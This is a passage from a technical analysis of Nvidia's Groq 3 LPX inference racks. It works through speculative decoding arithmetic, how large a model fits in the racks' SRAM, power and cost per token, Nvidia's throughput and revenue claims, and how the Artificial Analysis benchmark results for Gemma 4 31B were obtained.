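Moving the experts to LPX racks would remove that last factor, and faster experts could raise the gain further. Fu and colleagues project an ideal speedup of 2.48 with speculative decoding. That figure counts only the GPUs, not the LPX racks that an operator would also have to buy and power. It also refers to total output rather than the speed for one user.

Hadidi counts the power used by all the hardware and reaches a less favourable result. He models four types of accelerator, one of them based on Groq 3 LPX. Dividing decode did not reliably increase the number of requests served per kilowatt within set limits on delay, and most of the estimates were better when attention and the FFN stayed together. The largest advantage for dividing them arose because one more prefill machine happened to fit within the power limit. Hadidi worked at d-Matrix, which makes competing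 chips, while writing part of the study, but wrote it independently and in personal time. The two results can both be true, because an LPX rack can make each GPU more productive and still use more power than the extra output justifies.

The benefit of AFD also depends on the model's structure. In simulations of agent workloads, *When Does Disaggregation Pay?* (2026) varied how tightly a model compresses its keys and values. With very tight compression, attention spends most of its time reading weights, just as the FFN does, so there is little reason to run the two on different hardware. Dividing the work then reduced the performance of two of the three models to 0.93 and 0.81 times that of an undivided system. Using more experts per token also removed the advantage. AFD should therefore work best for models with large caches and few active experts.

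Nobody has published a measurement of this arrangement with an LPX rack. Nvidia's projection for an NVL72 paired with LPX uses a version of the open model GPT-OSS that Nvidia scaled up from 120 billion parameters to two trillion. Its claims of up to 35 times the throughput per megawatt of the older GB200 NVL72 also lack a published test. The speeds seem plausible given the time budget, but we can't tell from it how many users such a system would serve at once.

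### Drafting on the LPX rack, checking on the GPUs

Speculative decoding requires far fewer exchanges between the racks. The LPX rack runs the draft model and sends each draft to the large model on the GPUs, which return the position of the first mismatch.

The gain depends on how often the large model agrees with the draft. Suppose it accepts each drafted token with probability α, provided that it accepted all the earlier ones. The first token of a draft survives with probability α, the second with probability α², and so on. Counting the large model's own token, the expected number of tokens per check for a draft of k tokens is therefore:

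1 + α + α² + … + αᵏ = (1 − αᵏ⁺¹) ÷ (1 − α)

With α = 0.8 and four drafted tokens:

(1 − 0.8⁵) ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 3.36

Doubling the draft to eight tokens raises this only to 4.33, because a token is accepted only if all the earlier ones are. However long the draft, the average cannot exceed 1 ÷ (1 − α), which is five tokens per check here.

A fast draft model still helps, because the GPUs may have to wait for each draft. Suppose the large model takes 8 milliseconds to check a draft, so that it would produce 125 tokens per second on its own. The LPX rack took about 0.3 milliseconds per token to run Gemma 4 31B, and a smaller draft model should be at least as fast. The table compares drafting on the LPX rack with a draft model on GPUs that takes 2 milliseconds per token.

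| Draft length (α = 0.8) | Tokens per check | Speed with a GPU draft model | Speed with an LPX draft model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.36 | 210 tokens/s | 365 tokens/s |
| 8 | 4.33 | 180 tokens/s | 416 tokens/s |

Longer drafts save time overall on the LPX rack, but on the GPUs they take more time than they save. Nvidia also wants the draft model to start on the next draft while the GPUs check the last one. With these numbers, that would save little time, because drafting four tokens takes only 1.2 of every 9.2 milliseconds and the GPUs accept the whole draft just 41% of the time.

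An acceptance rate of 0.8 may be optimistic. Patel and colleagues put the usual gain at 1.5 to 2 tokens per step, and Fu and colleagues assumed about 1.8 with three drafted tokens. If that 1.8 includes the large model's own token, the acceptance rate is only about 0.47. The LPX system in the example would then reach about 200 tokens per second with four-token drafts.

Checking may also take longer than generating one token, particularly for an MoE with few users. R1 uses eight of its 256 routed experts per token. If routing were random, checking four drafted tokens and producing a fifth would require about 38 experts, with nearly five times as many weights to read as for one token. Neighbouring tokens probably share some experts, so the increase should be smaller. But if reading the extra weights doubled the time for a check to 16 milliseconds, the speed with α = 0.8 would fall from 365 to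 195 tokens per second. With a large batch, the GPUs already read most of the experts at every step, so checking mainly adds arithmetic.

This arrangement tolerates slow links much better than AFD. A four-token draft takes only a few bytes, and an 8.6-microsecond round trip adds only about 0.1% to an 8-millisecond check. Drafting also needs little SRAM. A 7-billion-parameter draft model at 8 bits, with a 5.7 GB cache for 100,000 tokens, takes about 13 GB, which fits in two of the LPX rack's 16 trays. Patel and colleagues expect some draft models to take tens of gigabytes and to use the DRAM attached to the FPGAs, but storing weights there would slow drafting considerably.

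Each rack keeps its own KV cache, so the draft model also has to process the whole input. At peak speed, two trays would process 100,000 tokens in about 40 milliseconds, short enough to fit within the large model's prefill.

Drafting on the LPX rack suits models that are too large for SRAM and text that a small model can predict, such as routine code. It helps least when the draft model is often wrong, and the large model's speed always sets the limit. Nvidia has published no speed measurements for an LPX rack drafting for a larger model on an NVL72, so the benefit on this hardware also remains a projection.

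## How large a model fits, and what speed costs in throughput

The 256 chips in an LPX rack together have 128 GB of SRAM, less than half the memory of one Rubin GPU. That SRAM has to hold the weights, programs and intermediate results, and in some arrangements the KV cache too.

Gemma 4 31B fits easily. Its weights take about 62 of the 256 chips at 8 bits each, or 123 at 16 bits.

The KV cache takes more working out, because Gemma has two kinds of layer. Raschka, in *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, counts 60 layers, of which 50 look back only 1,024 tokens and ten attend to the whole context. The Kaitchup's *Gemma 4 31B and 26B A4B* gives the remaining dimensions: 16 key-value heads of length 256 in the local layers, and four of length 512 in the global ones. With a cache stored at 8 bits and 100,000 tokens of context:

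Local layers: 50 × 2 × 16 × 256 × 1,024 = 0.42 GB

Global layers: 10 × 4 × 512 × 100,000 = 2.05 GB

The second line has no factor of 2 because Gemma's global layers use the same numbers as keys and values. The total is about 2.5 GB, or 4.5 GB if the software stores keys and values separately. For 32,768 tokens the same calculation gives 1.09 GB, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.10 GB, so 2.5 GB is probably the right total. At that size, the weights and one user's cache need 67 chips. A whole rack could hold the weights and up to 39 such caches, or fewer depending on how much space the programs take.

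The compiler still has to divide the cache by token position as well as by head, so that each chip holds the keys for only some of the tokens. If all 256 chips shared every layer and divided the cache only by head, 64 chips would hold identical copies of each head's cache, because each global layer has four heads. Every chip would then need 10 × 512 × 100,000 bytes, or 512 MB, which is more than its entire SRAM. The problem is worse for DeepSeek's compressed cache, because ordinary tensor parallelism copies it in full to every chip, as Hadidi notes.

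Patel and Singh estimate that running Llama 70B took about 576 of Groq's first-generation chips, in nine racks, and generated about 300 tokens per second for each user. At 8 bits per weight, 140 LP30s would hold the model's weights.

### Models that need several racks

For larger models, the GPUs can keep attention and the KV cache while the LPX racks hold only the feed-forward weights. StorageReview counted 669.1 billion of these in DeepSeek R1. At one byte each:

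669.1 GB ÷ 128 GB per rack = 5.2, so six racks

StorageReview estimated "roughly five" racks, but it mixed two units. Its figure of 623.1 GB for the weights is correct only in binary gigabytes, which are about 1.074 billion bytes each, and it divided that by a rack capacity in decimal gigabytes. The count also includes an extra layer that R1 can use to predict further tokens. Without that layer, the weights take up 11 GB less, but the model still needs six racks.

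The table applies the same arithmetic to other models. Three are leading open models of late 2026, and their sizes come from Artificial Analysis' comparison of large open models, *大型开放权重 AI 模型比较(>150B)*. Their feed-forward share is assumed to be 95% to 99%, the range StorageReview found in older models.

| Model | Total parameters | Feed-forward weights at 8 bits | LP30 chips | LPX racks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
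| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 115 GB | 230 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 552 billion | 524–546 GB | about 1,070 | 5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 685 billion, with the extra layer | 669 GB | 1,339 | 6 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 715–745 GB | about 1,460 | 6 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.03 trillion | 1,020 GB | 2,040 | 8 |
| Nvidia's scaled-up GPT-OSS | 2 trillion | 1,908 GB | 3,816 | 15 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 2,660–2,772 GB | about 5,430 | 21–22 |

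These rack counts are minimums. Kimi K2 would leave only 4 GB free across eight racks, so in practice it probably needs a ninth. GPT-OSS 120B fills 90% of one rack unless the LP30 can store 4-bit weights and expand them to the 8 bits its matrix units need. StorageReview concludes that the model fits in one rack with room to spare because it uses the 53 GB size of the 4-bit release. The LP35's 4-bit format should roughly halve all these counts if its SRAM stays the same size.

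The rack's 12 TB of DRAM could hold weights that don't fit in SRAM, but the experts have to stay in SRAM for fast output. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, suggests running a model like DeepSeek-V3 on a single rack by giving each of its 256 experts one LP30 and fetching the weights for later layers from DRAM while earlier layers run. One expert takes 44 MB per layer, or about 2.55 GB over 58 layers, so about 2.05 GB would have to come from DRAM on every pass. Over each LPU's 100-gigabit link to that DRAM, the transfer would take 164 milliseconds, which limits each user to about six tokens per second without speculative decoding.

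Most of that SRAM is idle at any moment. When R1 generates a token for one user, the LPX racks read nine experts in one layer, or 396 MB out of 669 GB, before moving to the next. Lockwood says any MoE necessarily leaves much of each LPX rack unused. Serving more users puts some of the idle SRAM to use, but a company has to buy all six racks to serve even one.

The minimum installation is therefore large. According to More Than Moore, Huang said in March that an installation could have up to 25% Groq chips. If that means a quarter of the racks, the 15 LPX racks for a two-trillion-parameter model would go with at least 45 NVL72 racks. A smaller operator could buy a higher proportion of LPX racks, but would have fewer GPUs to spread their cost across.

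### What a longer context adds

When the GPUs keep the KV cache, a longer context doesn't increase the memory needed on the LPX racks, because the feed-forward weights stay the same size. R1 therefore needs six racks at any context length.

When the LPX racks do all the decoding, they have to hold the attention weights and every user's cache as well. All of R1's weights together take about 685 GB, which leaves 83 GB free in six racks. With a 16-bit cache, the number of users falls quickly as the context grows:

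| Context | Cache per user | Users in six LPX racks | Users each further rack adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.7 GB | 118 | 182 |
| 100,000 tokens | 7.0 GB | 11 | 18 |
| 400,000 tokens | 28.1 GB | 2 | 4 |

One NVL72 rack has room for more than 700 caches of 400,000 tokens.

Newer models reduce the memory needed for the cache but not for the weights. According to *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* (Raschka, 2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps 69 layers that use Kimi Delta Attention and has 24 that use sparse attention, which reads only selected tokens. The delta-attention layers store a fixed-size summary, so only the other 24 need a cache that grows with the context. Sparse attention reduces reading time but not cache size, because the model may select any earlier token next time. If those 24 layers each store as much per token as R1's layers do, K3.1 Pro needs less than half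 of R1's cache but about four times R1's feed-forward weights.

### Power and energy per token

Nvidia's August announcement doesn't give the LPX rack's power consumption, and no official figure seems to be public. Hadidi estimates that a tray of eight LPUs draws 3 kilowatts (range 2.1 to 3.9), which makes 96 kilowatts per rack (range 67 to 125). The unconfirmed analyst estimate comes to 154 kilowatts for the LPUs alone. Nvidia's power management documentation uses a design power of 227 kilowatts for a Vera Rubin rack.

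Per kilowatt, the LPX rack has about 65 times the NVL72's memory bandwidth but only about 60% of its 8-bit arithmetic throughput, if the LPX rack draws 96 kilowatts. At 154 kilowatts, the figures are about 40 times and 37%. The GPUs can also calculate at 4 bits, which widens their lead in arithmetic. *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* argues that a watt spent on memory bandwidth produces more decode tokens than a watt spent on arithmetic. That holds only while memory is the bottleneck, and memory stops being the bottleneck at much smaller batch sizes on an LPU than on a GPU.

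The next table estimates the effect for Gemma 4 31B at 100,000 tokens of context, with a 2.5 GB cache per user. The GPU rows are upper limits set by memory bandwidth, with a separate copy of the model on each GPU. The LPX rows use the speed that Artificial Analysis measured for one user and Hadidi's power estimate. The last row assumes that requests from 16 users can move through the rack's 16 trays at the same time, each in a different tray, without slowing one another, which no published test has shown.

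| Arrangement | Tokens/s for one user | Tokens/s in total | Joules per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVL72, 100 users per GPU | 68 | 492,000 | 0.5 |
| NVL72, one user per GPU | 578 | 41,600 | 5.5 |
| LPX rack, one user | 3,431 | 3,431 | 28 |
| LPX rack, 16 users | 3,431 | 54,900 | 1.7 |

The comparison is rough. Real GPUs fall short of these ceilings, though speculative decoding would speed them up and may already have contributed to the LPX result. All the rows leave out prefill. Still, the estimates suggest why an operator might want both racks. GPUs with large batches use the least energy per token, but that advantage disappears at high speeds, where a well-filled LPX rack could be both faster and more efficient. An LPX rack serving a single user uses a lot of energy per token.

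Nvidia's Hot Chips charts show the same trade-off for the combined system. According to ServeTheHome's report on the talk, total output per watt fell as the LPUs took over more of the work, but speed per user rose to as much as five times what Rubin GPUs reach alone. The fivefold gain applies only at the fastest end of the curve, and ServeTheHome doesn't name the model or context behind it. Of all Nvidia's comparisons, this one comes closest to isolating what the LPX adds, because both systems use the same generation of GPU.

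Dividing decode gave no reliable gain per kilowatt in Hadidi's model, but doubling memory bandwidth cut the time per token by 39% to 49%. Doubling arithmetic speed cut it by at most 1.8%. A company that buys the LPX for its bandwidth is paying for speed, so it has to recover the cost from users who value speed.

### The 35x and 30x claims

Nvidia has published several large multiples for Vera Rubin, and only some of them involve the LPX.

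| Claim ("up to") | System | Compared with | Model and context | Speed for each user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35x throughput per megawatt | NVL72 with LPX | GB200 NVL72 | Trillion-parameter MoE, 400,000 tokens | 400 tokens/s |
| 10x revenue | NVL72 with LPX | Probably GB200 NVL72 | Several models, 32,000 to 400,000 tokens | Varies by price tier |
| 5x interactivity | NVL72 with LPX | Rubin GPUs alone | Not given | Fastest end of the curve |
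| 30x throughput per megawatt | NVL72 alone | GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 140,000 tokens | Not given |
| 35x lower cost per token | NVL72 alone | GB300 NVL72 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Not given |

The first claim has the clearest terms. In its post on scaling, Nvidia specifies 400 tokens per second per user with a 400,000-token context. On the LPX product page, it labels the performance as projected and subject to change, and lists a two-trillion-parameter MoE for that context length. The model appears to be Nvidia's scaled-up version of GPT-OSS, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison even with the right hardware. Nvidia also doesn't say how many LPX racks the result assumes. At 8 bits per parameter, the model needs at least 15, which by Hadidi's estimate would draw about 1.4 megawatts, as much as six NVL72 racks.

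A multiple of 35 doesn't require hardware that is 35 times better. Suppose systems A and B draw the same power and run a 31-billion-parameter model with a 1 GB cache per user. System A reads 19.2 TB/s from memory. System B reads twice as much, and both have enough memory for all their users. The number of users each can serve at a given speed is the bandwidth divided by that speed, minus the 31 GB of weights:

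| Speed promised to each user | Users on A | Users on B | B's advantage in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens/s | 161 | 353 | 2.2x |
| 400 tokens/s | 17 | 65 | 3.8x |
| 600 tokens/s | 1 | 33 | 33x |

At 600 tokens per second, system A uses nearly all its bandwidth to read the weights and can serve only one user, so a twofold difference in hardware becomes a 33-fold difference in throughput. At slightly higher speeds, A cannot serve even one user, and the ratio has no limit. The older GB200 is probably near that point at 400 tokens per second with a two-trillion-parameter model. The 35x figure may well be accurate for a company that must deliver that speed, but it is a poor guide for one whose users are content with 50 tokens per second.

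Part of the gain also comes from replacing GB200 with Rubin GPUs, which an operator could do without buying an LPX rack. Readers could isolate the LPX's contribution only if Nvidia published the throughput of Rubin alone at the same speed, context and power.

Nvidia's 30x throughput figure is for the NVL72 alone, compared with the GB300 NVL72 on AgentX, an agent workload from SemiAnalysis. Nvidia also claimed up to 35 times lower cost per token for the NVL72, which is separate from its claim of 35x throughput with the LPX. The two throughput claims use different models, contexts and baselines, so dividing 35 by 30 to conclude that the LPX adds about 17% would be meaningless. StorageReview notes that the NVL72's advantage also widens as the required speed rises.

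None of these claims shows how the LPX performs on a large model in service. Nvidia's test result is for Gemma, which fits in one rack, and Tom's Hardware notes that the Hot Chips talk did not cover trillion-parameter MoE models, where memory capacity becomes the main constraint.

### The revenue projection

The claim of ten times the revenue adds assumed prices to the projected throughput. On its product page, Nvidia lists five tiers, with prices per million tokens:

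| Tier | Price | Model | Cached context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Qwen-3, 235 billion parameters | 32,000 tokens |
| Medium | $3 | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 128,000 tokens |
| High | $6 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 128,000 tokens |
| Premium | $45 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 tokens |
| Ultra | $150 | GPT-MoE, 2 trillion | 400,000 tokens |

The two most expensive tiers use the same model with the same context, so most of the increase from $45 to $150 must be a charge for speed. Revenue depends heavily on that charge. If an operator moves a megawatt from the High tier to Ultra and its output falls to a tenth, revenue from that megawatt rises to 2.5 times what it was, because each token sells for 25 times as much. If competition pushes the Ultra price down to $45, the same move cuts that revenue by a quarter.

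At $150 per million tokens, a user receiving 400 tokens per second would pay $216 for an hour of continuous output. Some companies may pay that for urgent work, but the projection holds only if enough of them do to keep the hardware busy.

Lockwood objects that revenue per gigawatt leaves out the cost of buying the hardware and assumes operators sell everything the hardware can produce all year. Lockwood puts the cost of a gigawatt data centre with Nvidia's previous generation of GPUs at about $10 billion, a third of the yearly revenue Nvidia projected for it. New hardware may also take a year to start earning, and by one analysis Lockwood cites, GPU computing time loses 70% to 80% of its value in two years. Lockwood still thinks power, speed and throughput are the right things to compare. The 10x figure is best read as what an operator could earn if it sold all its fast tokens at Nvidia's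 assumed prices, and profit could grow by much less.

### Price and cost per token

Nvidia gave no price for the rack and no cost per token in its August announcement. Lockwood expects an LPU to cost much less than a Rubin GPU because it has no HBM, but a large model needs thousands of LPUs.

Electricity is probably a small part of the cost. At Lockwood's price of $100 per megawatt-hour, the 28 joules per token estimated for a single Gemma user would cost $0.78 per million tokens. With 16 users, the cost would be about $0.05 per million.

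The purchase price matters more. If a rack runs Gemma for three years and is busy half the time, every million dollars of its price adds about $6.20 per million tokens with one user at a time, or $0.39 with 16. These figures exclude the GPUs that handle prefill, cooling, buildings and staff. The sixteenfold difference comes entirely from how many users the rack serves at once. Keeping that number high is harder with fast output because users send requests in bursts and expect an immediate response.

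Patel and colleagues concluded in March that LPUs alone are not economical for serving tokens at scale, because the weights fill the SRAM and leave little room for users' caches. They also argued that customers will pay a large premium for speed, so pairing LPUs with GPUs could make sense. Jon Peddie Research's *Groq 3 LPX accelerates agentic inference* lists deployment economics and utilization among the larger remaining tests. Without a rack price, a measured power figure and results with many simultaneous users, outside analysts can't calculate a reliable cost per token for the LPX.

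## What the benchmarks measured

On 21 August 2026, Artificial Analysis measured the output speed of an LPX rack running Gemma 4 31B. The median was 3,431 output tokens per second with 100,000 input tokens and 3,382 with 10,000. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis took the median of 50 requests, with only one running at a time.

Nvidia's account of the test doesn't give the length of the 50 answers. If they averaged 5,000 tokens, the rack needed only 73 seconds to generate them all. That is long enough to establish a typical speed, but not to show how well a service would perform over days of use. Artificial Analysis tested public services over a longer period. According to its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, it ran its benchmark every three hours at the time and based its headline speeds on the previous 72 hours.

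These counts used o200k_base, which OpenAI developed for its own models, as the common tokenizer. If Gemma's own tokenizer produced 5% more tokens from the same text, the rack's speed would be about 3,600 tokens per second. The choice of tokenizer doesn't affect comparisons between companies running the same model, but later figures are harder to compare with these because Artificial Analysis switched on 3 November to the token counts that each provider reports.

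A chart in StorageReview's article shows 3,401 tokens per second for the 100,000-token test. Nvidia's technical post and Tom's Hardware both give 3,431, which is probably correct. The chart may show a different batch of requests or contain an error. The gap is less than 1%, smaller than the 1.4% difference between the two Artificial Analysis results, in which the rack was faster on the longer input. A longer input shouldn't make the rack faster, so differences this small probably come from the particular texts in each test.

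### The wait before the first token

Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 제공업체 벤치마킹 및 분석* explains that, before the November change, output speed measured how fast a model generated tokens once it had started to respond. The August figures therefore leave out the wait for the first token. The figure of 3,431 tokens per second covers only decode and excludes the time the system spent processing 100,000 tokens of input.

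Since 3 November, Artificial Analysis has divided output tokens by the full duration of the request, including the wait for the first token. This is closer to what a user experiences, and it gives much lower speeds when the input is long and the answer short. Nvidia's account of the August test does not give the time to first token. The table shows how different waits would affect a 2,000-token answer, assuming the same wait for the LPX rack and for a service that generates 870 tokens per second, roughly the speed of the rack's nearest rival.

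| Wait for the first token | LPX rack (tokens/s over the whole request) | Rival (tokens/s over the whole request) | LPX lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 3,431 | 870 | 3.9x |
| 0.35 s | 2,140 | 760 | 2.8x |
| 1 s | 1,260 | 610 | 2.1x |
| 3 s | 560 | 380 | 1.5x |

A single Rubin GPU would need about 0.35 seconds for this prefill at its peak speed, so real waits are likely to be longer unless several GPUs share the work. Longer answers reduce the effect of the wait. With 10,000 output tokens and a one-second wait, the LPX rack would still be 3.2 times as fast.

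The wait before generation starts can reverse a ranking based on output speed. Around October, the AI hardware company SambaNova generated Gemma's output at 488 tokens per second and the software company Modular at 290. Yet Modular's answer began after 6.4 seconds and SambaNova's after 6.8, according to Artificial Analysis, including the time taken to generate the reasoning that Gemma writes first. SambaNova generated that reasoning faster, so it must have taken longer to start generating.

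### The rack's location and the quality of its output

Nvidia says the rack was in its own data centres, while Tom's Hardware describes an endpoint "served through Google Cloud". (An endpoint is a hosted copy of a model that other software can call over a network.) Nvidia is better placed to know where its rack was. Tom's Hardware may have mentioned Google Cloud because the requests came from Artificial Analysis's testing software, which runs there, or because Nvidia routed the traffic through Google's network.

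The location makes little difference to the measured speed, because distance delays the first token but the rest arrive about as fast as the rack produces them.

Output quality matters more, because a provider can speed up a model by making it slightly worse, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. Nvidia says tests by both companies found no loss of precision or quality in the configuration used for the two measurements. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) compares public endpoints with copies of the same models that Artificial Analysis runs itself, and 24 of the 103 endpoints scored statistically below those copies. The index gives equal weight to tool use, scientific reasoning and recall from inputs of about 100,000 tokens.

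Gemma isn't one of the six models in the index, and Nvidia hasn't described its own check in similar detail. The index's margin of error averages about 4.3 points, and a comparable check on the LPX could miss a loss smaller than that. "No loss of precision" may also mean that the rack ran Gemma with 16-bit weights. Switching to 8 bits would probably add little speed if all the chips share each layer, because reading the weights would then take only a tiny part of the time per token.

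The test is still much better evidence than Nvidia's projections, because Artificial Analysis timed working hardware with a workload it already used for other companies. Igor Arsovski, who presented the LPX at Hot Chips, told the audience the aim was to offer independent benchmarks they could trust.

### The fourfold lead

Nvidia says that the rack was four times as fast as the "nearest alternative platform", which it doesn't name. Pixel Magazine's *Groq 3 da Nvidia dispara tokens* (2026) identifies it as a system from Cerebras, which makes each of its processors from an entire silicon wafer, and gives its speed as 882 tokens per second. ServeTheHome also thought it looked like a Cerebras machine, the CS-3. Tom's Hardware puts the speed at 870. Artificial Analysis remeasured public services every few hours, so the two publications may have seen different updates. The LPX rack was 3.9 times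 as fast by either figure.

Cerebras also keeps weights in on-chip SRAM, so the 4x claim doesn't compare the LPX with a GPU.

The LPX rack handled one request at a time on a private endpoint, while Cerebras ran a public service that other customers could use during the test. Since 3 November, Artificial Analysis has measured every workload with several requests in progress at once. Before that, it tested single and parallel prompts separately, so in August it probably sent single prompts to Cerebras too, and the main difference in test conditions was the traffic from Cerebras's other customers.

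Artificial Analysis would not allow a public service to be tested under the LPX rack's conditions. Its rules forbid providers from sending its requests to reserved hardware or processing them in unusually small batches, either of which could make a service look faster than it is for ordinary customers. The rules cover public endpoints, so Nvidia didn't break them by using a private one. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains that its results should represent the performance customers get, rather than a hardware platform's maximum. Nvidia compared a speed close to its own hardware's maximum with the speed customers were getting from Cerebras.

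An older result suggests how much the conditions may have mattered. In June, Cerebras (2026) announced that Artificial Analysis had measured Gemma 4 31B at 1,851 tokens per second on Cerebras's service. Cerebras didn't give the input length, but Artificial Analysis had used 10,000 tokens as its default since March. At that length, the LPX rack was about 1.8 times as fast.

If the June test did use 10,000 tokens, Cerebras was less than half as fast in August with 100,000. The longer context, heavier traffic or both could explain the drop. If traffic caused all of it, the LPX rack's lead at 100,000 tokens would shrink to about 1.9x at Cerebras's June speed. The 4x figure is fair for long inputs but too high for short ones if context length was the only cause. Agents often work with long contexts, so 100,000 tokens is a reasonable length for Nvidia to emphasize. A private Cerebras system might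 also have beaten the June figure of 1,851, which seems to come from a public preview.

| System running Gemma 4 31B | Tokens/s | Input tokens | Date (2026) | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPX rack | 3,431 | 100,000 | August | Private, one request at a time |
| LPX rack | 3,382 | 10,000 | August | Same private system |
| Cerebras | 870–882 | 100,000 | August | Public service |
| Cerebras | 1,851 | Probably 10,000 | June | Public preview |
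| SambaNova | 488 | 10,000 | Around October | Public service |
| Modular, 4-bit weights | 290 | 10,000 | Around October | Public service |
| FriendliAI | 139 | 10,000 | Around October | Public service |

All the speeds in the table come from Artificial Analysis and exclude the wait for the first token. Public services' speeds also depend on how many users each company batches together. SiliconFlow, the slowest provider in the autumn list, generated 8.8 tokens per second with the same model, 1/55 of SambaNova's speed. Nvidia's lead over these providers therefore doesn't show how fast their hardware would be for a single user.

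By autumn, developers could no longer repeat the original comparison on the services that Artificial Analysis listed. Cerebras had offered Gemma 4 31B "for a limited time" and was not among the 11 providers listed around October. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B (Reasoning) API 服务商基准测试与分析*, from November, lists ten providers and again includes neither Cerebras nor an LPX service. The fastest result for this model is still from a system that no listed provider has offered to the public.

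### Nvidia's own speed tests

Nvidia also ran the coding questions from SPEED-Bench, an open set of prompts for testing speculative decoding. The benchmark measures how quickly a system generates answers and doesn't check whether the code works. On the same Gemma model, the LPX rack reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second, 39% more than in the 100,000-token test. It generated a fifth of the answers at more than 5,520 tokens per second.

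The choice of benchmark and the spread of speeds both suggest that the rack used speculative decoding, though Nvidia doesn't say so. Artificial Analysis uses a wide range of prompts partly because the technique speeds up some prompts more than others. Code has many predictable parts, such as repeated variable names and closing brackets, that a draft model can guess.

Small differences in predictability are enough to produce Nvidia's numbers. Suppose the draft model proposes four tokens at a time and every pass through the main model takes equally long. The earlier formula then gives these results:

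| Test | Speed | Tokens per pass | Share of drafted tokens accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, 100,000 tokens | 3,431 | 2.42 | 63% |
| SPEED-Bench coding, median | 4,767 | 3.36 | 80% |
| SPEED-Bench coding, fastest fifth starts at | 5,520 | 3.90 | 87–88% |

The 80% rate for the median is an assumption, and the other two rates are calculated from it. The calculation also assumes that the rack used speculative decoding in the Artificial Analysis test. Nvidia had little reason to turn it off, because the simplest form doesn't change the text, but the rack might have reached 3,431 without it and gained 39% on code by using it.

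The speeds measured with speculative decoding are real, since users receive all the tokens. But a company can't assume its own workload will run at 4,767 tokens per second, because text that is hard to predict, such as an unusual proof or a list of random identifiers, would be slower.

The demonstration at Hot Chips was faster still, at 10,996 tokens per second. According to Tom's Hardware, Arsovski told the audience that this figure was "self-reported". The four-token draft in the example above can't explain this speed, because it yields at most five tokens per pass, or about 7,100 tokens per second. The demonstration must have used longer drafts, faster passes or several requests at once, or else the rack accepted fewer drafted tokens in the other tests than the example assumes. Until Nvidia publishes the prompt and the number of requests, the figure only indicates what the rack can do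 in favourable conditions.

### Single decisions instead of long answers

Nvidia's newest measurements, from 1 December, cover a different kind of work. Nvidia (2026) describes a security program that checks every message an agent sends or receives and every tool it wants to use. For each check, a decision model reads the text and returns one decision, such as whether to allow an action, with probabilities. A single agent session can need tens or hundreds of these decisions, and each may delay the agent.

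Nvidia tested several models with cybersecurity companies. With Gemma 4 31B, the LPX rack's median decision latency was 11 times lower than the comparison system's. Its 95th-percentile latency, the time within which 95% of decisions arrive, was 26 times lower. The rack was about 17 times as fast with ModernBERT, a language model used for tasks like classification, and about 30 times as fast with Clef 27B, an open decision model, at contexts of 8,000 and 16,000 tokens.

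These multiples come from a machine-written summary at the top of Nvidia's post. In the introduction, Nvidia claims speeds "up to 20x faster" than hardware common in the cybersecurity industry, which doesn't match the 30x for Clef. The two figures may use different baselines, or one may be wrong. Either way, the baseline is hardware that security companies commonly use, which may be much slower than the best GPU available.

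The consistency of the timing is more informative. On the LPX rack, the 95th-percentile latency was within 2% of the median. Combining this with the 11x and 26x figures gives the spread on the comparison system:

26 × 1.02 ÷ 11 = 2.4

One decision in 20 on that system therefore took at least 2.4 times as long as the median. An agent that waits for 100 decisions would face about five such delays.

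This result also helps to explain the SPEED-Bench spread. A single decision has no later tokens to draft, so speculative decoding can't affect its timing. If the rack's latency varies by only about 2% on such work, hardware variation is unlikely to explain why a fifth of the coding answers ran at least 16% faster than the median. A much better explanation is that the main model accepted more drafted tokens for some answers than for others.

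The decision tests are less informative about generating long answers. A decision model mostly processes its input, much as in prefill, and then stops, so an 11-fold gain on these tests doesn't imply an 11-fold gain in tokens per second.

### Tests still to come

None of the published LPX speed tests measured how long a coding agent takes to finish a task. Artificial Analysis timed single requests in its August LPX test and added agent workloads, with many turns and tool calls, in November. SPEED-Bench times the answers to coding questions, but an agent also has to run its code, read the errors and try again.

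Gemma 4 31B would be a weak model for such a test in any case. Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* lists scores of 43.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, 0.0% on the newer version 4.1, and 0.0% on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, which tests software engineering in open-source projects. The model scores 4 on Artificial Analysis' overall intelligence index, where the median for open models of similar size is 11. Nvidia calls Gemma agentic, and it may do well on simpler jobs, but the companies most willing to pay for a fast coding agent will probably want a stronger model.

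Nobody has published the LPX rack's speed with many users at once. Artificial Analysis has a separate category that would suit the LPX well, in which it can test dedicated systems under increasing load. If a cloud company opens an LPX service to the public, its regular benchmark would also test that service under concurrent load, include the wait for the first token and count failed requests as a speed of zero.

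There is also still no test of a large MoE model running on LPX and NVL72 racks together. Such a test would show how well several racks work together, how much latency the links to the GPUs add, and how often the FPGAs wait for data.

A benchmark with common rules for all vendors would make it easier to compare the LPX with its rivals. MLPerf, a long-running family of industry benchmarks, gained a version for AI services, MLPerf Endpoints v1.0, in November 2026. It is unclear whether Nvidia submitted the LPX for testing.

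## How much faster generation speeds up a coding agent

The more time a coding agent spends generating tokens, as a share of its total running time, the more the LPX rack's speed helps. Several groups measured that share on slower hardware in 2025 and 2026.

### The agent's loop

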